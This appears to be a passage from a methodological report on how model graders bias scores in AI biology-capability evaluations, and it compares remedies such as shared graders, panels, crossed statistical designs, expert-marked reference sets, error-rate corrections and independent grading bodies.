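The simplest remedy is to have the same grader mark every model. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra this way, partly to minimise variation between model families. If A's grader marked both invented models, the false lead would fall from 15 points to 5. The remaining 5 points come from family bias, which using a single grader does not remove. Terra also marked its own answers and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same bias could have affected that test.

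The size of the gap between two tools' scores can still depend on the grader. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports by three AI research tools on 65 questions. Both graders put Google's tool first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third. Sonnet gave Google a statistically significant lead of 7.2 points over OpenAI, while Gemini gave it a lead of 3.9 points, which was not significant. Bias toward a grader's own model family doesn't explain this difference, because Gemini is Google's model and gave Google's tool the smaller lead.

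Using a different grader for each tool could have reversed their ranking. OpenAI's tool scored 77.1% with Gemini as the grader, and Google's scored 69.2% with Sonnet. Using the same grader for all of them prevents this, even if nobody knows which grader is right.

Grading every answer with the same model is easy within one company. Between companies, someone has to collect both sets of answers, and both companies have to accept the same grader. An open-weight model would be easier to agree on than a rival's product, because everyone could run the same version for as long as they liked.

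### Panels of graders

A panel has graders from several model families mark each answer, then averages their scores or takes a vote. Suppose the panel for the two invented models consists of A's grader, B's grader and an unrelated grader that adds 8 points to every score. The averages are 65.7 for A and 64.7 for B, a false lead of only one point. The lead is small because each grader's favouritism counts for a third of the average, and the favouritism of A's grader partly cancels that of B's. But both scores are still about five points too high, so the panel would be much better for ranking the models than for comparing either with a safety threshold.

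Pombal and colleagues found that panels reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and that including accurate graders helped more than including many families. The membership also has to be balanced. In *Who Judges Matters*, 18.5% of head-to-head results changed when the mix of families was changed from a panel that gave every family equal weight. Reflection AI's jury for World-Class Biology had members from rivals' families but none from Beam's, so their biases could not fully cancel.

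The voting rule matters too, and Rao and Callison-Burch's software offers several. Suppose each of three graders passes 95% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Votes needed to pass | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| One grader working alone | 95% | 25% |
| Any one of three | over 99% | 58% |
| Two of three | 99% | 16% |
| All three | 86% | 2% |

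Real graders do not make independent mistakes, so the majority vote's advantage over a single grader may be smaller than it looks. If all three graders made exactly the same mistakes, the majority would pass 25% of bad answers, the same as a single grader.

Statisticians estimate how much independent information a panel contains with

effective number of graders = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known labels. The correlation was 0.56, so the three graders were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, the vote did worse than the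 average member, at 68% against 71%.

Adding more graders doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. By the same calculation, no number of similar models could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Weighting the better graders more heavily, or combining votes in other standard ways, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

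A panel vote can correct a mistake only if most of the graders avoid it, so shared errors survive. In the earlier PCR example, an answer recommended adding a large amount of EDTA, which would stop the reaction, but no rubric criterion mentioned it. Every grader on a panel would receive the same rubric, so all of them might give the answer full marks. Models may also have learned the same false belief from similar training text. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

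A panel can therefore reduce family bias and still be barely more accurate than its best member. Adding weaker models makes the graders more independent of one another, but those models also make more errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of graders doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

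Panels can also make a result look too certain if a tester counts three votes on one answer as three separate pieces of evidence, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, a difference between two sets of answers appeared statistically significant only because of this mistake. Counting each question once avoids the problem.

None of these experiments used laboratory answers, so the correlations could differ in a biology test. Using three graders instead of one also triples the number of calls, which is a large increase when every criterion has its own call.

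### A crossed design

In a crossed design, several graders all mark the answers of several model families, and a statistical analysis estimates each source of error. In the invented example, model A leads model B by 5 points when A's grader marks both and trails by 2 points when B's grader does.

The two results differ by 7 points, which is the graders' total favouritism (5 + 2). The average lead is 1.5 points, which is the true gap of zero plus half the difference in favouritism. Testers can therefore tell from the comparison that the graders are biased, but not how biased each one is, and the average lead is correct only if both graders favour their own models equally. Testers need expert marks, or an unrelated grader they trust, to separate the two biases.

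*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at AISI, 2025) gives a general method for this kind of analysis. In its example, an imaginary researcher scores 100 answers from 1 to 10, then gives the same answers to a model grader. The statistical model assumes that every answer has a position on a continuous hidden scale. Cut-points estimated from the data divide this scale into the ten possible scores, so moving from 8 to 9 can take a bigger improvement than moving from 4 to 5.

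Florence first wants to know whether the grader is stricter than she is:

hidden score = baseline + grader effect.

The grader effect shifts scores up or down depending on who marked the answer. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. If the whole range for the difference between Florence and the grader is below zero, she has good evidence that the grader is stricter.

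Her 100 answers turn out to be 50 from model A and 50 from model B, to the same questions. She can therefore add a term for the model that wrote the answer:

hidden score = baseline + grader effect + model effect.

This estimates the gap between the models and the gap between the graders from the same data. But it assumes that a grader is equally strict with both models, so it can't detect favouritism. Florence brings in a second model grader, from model B's family, and adds a term for every combination of grader and model:

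hidden score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader–model effect.

If developer A's grader scores model A in particular too leniently, the grader–model effect for that pair will be high. That effect should be compared with the same grader's effect for model B and with the other grader's effect for model A.

Florence's colleagues then help with the marking, and she tries more model graders. She puts the people in one group and the models in another, and the method estimates each grader's strictness and the average strictness of each group. If a grader has marked only a few answers, the method moves its estimate closer to its group's average, so a few odd marks don't make it look extreme. Comparing the two averages can show whether model graders as a group differ from people, which is impossible with a panel made up only of models.

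The last additions are a term for each question and a term for each combination of grader and question. They distinguish hard questions from questions that a particular grader marks harshly, but they require several answers to every question. Florence can also add the length of the answer, to check whether a grader's apparent favouritism is a preference for long answers.

The method can also explain why graders disagree. In one example, human and model graders agree very poorly, but agreement rises sharply when Florence removes each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores. The graders mostly differed in how strict they were, which she could not have learned from a single agreement statistic.

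All of Florence's data are simulated, so *Skewed Score* shows how to analyse a real test but not how well the method works on one. Even in the simulation, the ranges for the favouritism effects partly overlap, and Dubois and colleagues say she would need more data for a firm conclusion. The effects are also measured on the hidden scale, so readers have to convert them to see the difference in points.

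Real crossed designs are large. *Who Judges Matters* needed 9,312 judgements for four families, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three people mark each of 5,364 answers. Researchers can run such studies with public models and harmless prompts, but two competing developers would have to exchange answers from their dangerous-capability tests or give them to a third party.

### A shared set of answers that experts have marked

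Developers could all run their graders on a common set of expert-marked answers instead of exchanging test answers. Each developer would publish its grader's marks, and readers could use them to put the graders on the same scale.

Suppose the experts' average mark for the set is 60, while A's grader gives it 68 and B's gives it 56. A reader can subtract 8 points from A's reported 73 and add 4 points to B's 58, for adjusted scores of 65 and 62. This reduces A's false lead from 15 points to 3 without either developer seeing the other's test answers. The remaining 3 points are family bias, which the adjustment misses because the set's answers came from unrelated models. If the set also included answers from A's and B's families, readers could work out a separate adjustment for each family.

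The set needs weak, middling and strong answers, because a grader's error may change with the quality of the answers. The lenient grader in an earlier table gave 60% to a model that should have scored 50%. Subtracting ten points from all of that grader's scores would correct this one, but a model that should have scored 10% would get 22%, and one that should have scored 90% would get 78%.

The nearest thing to a shared set in chemistry is RiceChem, which contains 1,240 answers by college students to four exam questions, with human verdicts on 27 criteria. Because the set is public, Rao and Callison-Burch could compare Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy of about 80% with results that other researchers had published for GPT-4 (70.9%) and for a small model trained on the task (86.8%). The answers average about 120 words and come from students, so they would be a poor guide to how a grader marks a long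 protocol written by a language model.

For biology, *BioMARS 2.0* has expert-confirmed scores for 376 protocols, written for 47 tasks with one checklist per task. But the experts reviewed marks that a system had already proposed, and people who see a proposed mark may stay close to it. Experts should therefore mark the answers in a shared set without seeing proposed marks.

Experts would only have to mark the set once, and all the developers could share the cost. Two experts each marking all 200 answers, at the eight minutes per answer assumed earlier, would need about 53 hours in total. The more serious problem is that a public set would have to be harmless, and a grader that marks answers about tomato PCR fairly might refuse to read a dangerous protocol or mark it differently. A developer could also tune its grader's prompt to do well on the public answers, so somebody would have to keep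 part of the set secret.

### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

A developer can also measure its grader's mistakes on its own test and correct the score. Experts mark a sample of the answers, and the developer counts how many good answers the grader passes (the true-pass rate) and how many bad ones it passes (the false-pass rate). Rearranging the pass-rate equation from earlier gives

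true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

Suppose a grader with a false-pass rate of 25% and a true-pass rate of 95% passes 60% of a model's answers. It would pass 25% if all the answers were bad and 95% if all were good. The score of 60% is halfway between the two, so the correction gives (60 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25) = 50%, meaning half the answers should pass.

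Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction. The correction removes both leniency and family bias if the error rates are right for the model being tested.

But the experts' sample is small, so the error rates are uncertain. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected score:

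variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/b + p² × t(1 − t)/g] ÷ (t − f)².

Here o is the observed rate over n test answers, p is the corrected rate, f and t are the false-pass and true-pass rates, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good answers in the experts' sample. The first term is the uncertainty from the test, and the other two are the uncertainty from the sample.

Suppose the experts mark 100 answers, half of them good, and the test has so many other answers that the first term is negligible. The corrected score is then 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points. If the test has only 108 answers, the margin grows to about 16 points. Halving the part of the margin that comes from the expert-marked sample requires four times as many expert marks.

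If experts marked 100 answers without a model grader, the margin would also be about ten points, so correcting a grader this lenient adds almost no precision. A careful grader that passed 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones would cut the margin to about five points on a very large test. Lee and colleagues checked seven graders on a public set of chatbot comparisons. For all seven, using the human marks directly would have given a more precise result than using the same number to correct the grader.

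Experts could mark every answer in a test as small as ProtocolQA. Marking 108 short answers at eight minutes each would take about 14 hours. The correction makes more sense for long protocols and for tests with many repeated attempts.

#### Why each model needs its own error rates

A grader's error rates need to be measured separately for each model, because they can differ between models. The grader in the earlier example passed 95% of good answers from both models, but it passed 25% of bad answers from its own family's model and 5% of those from a rival's. It therefore reported 60% and 50% for two models that both deserved 50%. A developer that applied its own family's error rates to both scores would correctly lower the 60% to 50%, but it would also lower the rival's 50% to 36%, widening the false gap from 10 points to 14. With the rival's own error rates, the rival's corrected score is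 (50 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5) = 50%, and the gap disappears.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a worse case with real biology questions from a general knowledge benchmark. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more of them correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large graded the answers, its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The 95% interval for the corrected gap ran from 19 to 49 points, so the result looked certain even though it ranked the models in the wrong order.

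Mistral Large marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's, even though it belongs to neither model's family, so a developer can't avoid the problem by choosing an unrelated grader. The difference between its true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The formula divides by this difference, which for Gemma multiplies any small mistake by about 11.

Separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, did better:

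estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on the test − grader's average on the sample).

The multiplier λ shrinks towards zero when the grader is unreliable, so the estimate relies more on the experts' marks. This estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 14.9-point lead was much too large. PPI++ requires the experts' sample to resemble the test. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it still works when the sample contains a different share of good answers from the test, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Neither method makes a grader useful if it can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones.

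Measuring error rates separately for two models doubles the experts' work. With 100 marked answers per model and the lenient grader from the first example, the margin of error on the gap between the models would be about 14 points even on a very large test, which is larger than many of the gaps readers care about. *LabCompiler* has a suitable design because its experts marked a 30% sample that included answers from every model and task category, and they didn't know what had written them.

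### Grading by an independent body

An independent body could hold the rubrics and grade every developer's model. This would give all the models the same questions, grader, scoring rule and treatment of refusals, which no other remedy on this list does. The body could also have experts mark answers and calculate error rates without any developer seeing another's answers. SecureBio already writes tests and has run them on unreleased OpenAI models, and AISI has its own questions, graders and experts.

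*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that human experts scored about 20% on OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions, while OpenAI's released models scored about 0% because they refused every question. An outside tester who compared two public models on such a test would mostly learn which one refuses more. A fair comparison needs versions of both models that answer, or at least the same safeguards on each, and only the developers can provide those.

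Secrecy is easier to manage with one body than with several companies, but the body still has to choose a grader. If it uses a commercial model, one company's hazardous answers may pass through a competitor's servers, and the model may refuse to mark them. An open-weight model run on the body's own computers avoids both problems but might be less accurate than the best commercial models.

Independence doesn't make a grader accurate either. AISI's grader was badly wrong about the petunia, and AISI knew this only because it had experts re-mark the answers. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sensibly prefers fully automatic scoring, then a validated model grader, with expert marking as a last resort because it is slow. An independent body would still need experts to mark some answers to validate its model grader.

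An outside grader also stops a developer from choosing the method that makes its own model look best. This is probably its most important advantage over the statistical remedies, which a developer can apply selectively. But a grader that relies on developers for early access may be reluctant to offend them, so it should publish its rules for grading and for handling refusals before it sees the results.

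### Regrading stored answers

When a developer changes its grader, as OpenAI did before it tested ChatGPT agent, it can use the new grader to regrade its old models' stored answers. This removes the effect of the change from comparisons over time and takes far less compute than running the old models again. The new grader's family bias and shared errors remain, and regrading doesn't make another developer's scores more comparable unless that developer regrades its answers with the same model.

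A developer that changes its grader can also reuse the experts' marks. Those marks don't depend on the grader, so the developer can run the new grader on the same sample and calculate new error rates without hiring anyone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that published guidance from LangChain and Microsoft already recommends rerunning a new grader on the same human-marked set. However, the old sample can't supply error rates for testing a new model, because the grader may make different mistakes on that model's answers.

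To know when to regrade, a developer has to notice that the grader has changed. To catch unannounced updates, it could have the grader re-mark a fixed set of stored answers every month, and regrade everything if the average score moved by more than it usually does between runs. The developer would have to store these answers securely, because a collection of a model's best replies to a dangerous-biology test is itself hazardous.

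### What a report should state

A reader who wants to compare two developers' scores needs at least the following from each:

- the version of the test, the number of questions and the scoring rule
- the exact version of the grader or panel, with any voting rule, and whether it marked both models
- the refusal rate, how the score counts refusals and which safeguards were on
- the number of answers from each model that experts marked, and the grader's true-pass and false-pass rates for each (or its average difference from the experts, if answers receive points)
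- whether the score is raw or corrected, with a margin that includes the uncertainty in the error rates

This covers less than the STREAM standard in some respects, but goes beyond it by including the separate error rates. A developer that has measured these rates for only one model should say so and make a weaker claim about the comparison.

Developers can publish everything on this list without revealing a hazardous rubric, but keeping the rubric secret makes it harder to check whether it is fair. A secret rubric could omit a valid method that a rival's model proposes, or give too much credit for vague advice. Experts who followed it would make the same mistakes as the grader, so the published error rates would look low. Somebody outside the company therefore has to read the rubric, ideally alongside answers from several model families. For comparisons between companies, the independent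 statement that McCaslin and colleagues ask for should also say whether the rubric gives equal credit to equally good methods, whichever model proposed them.
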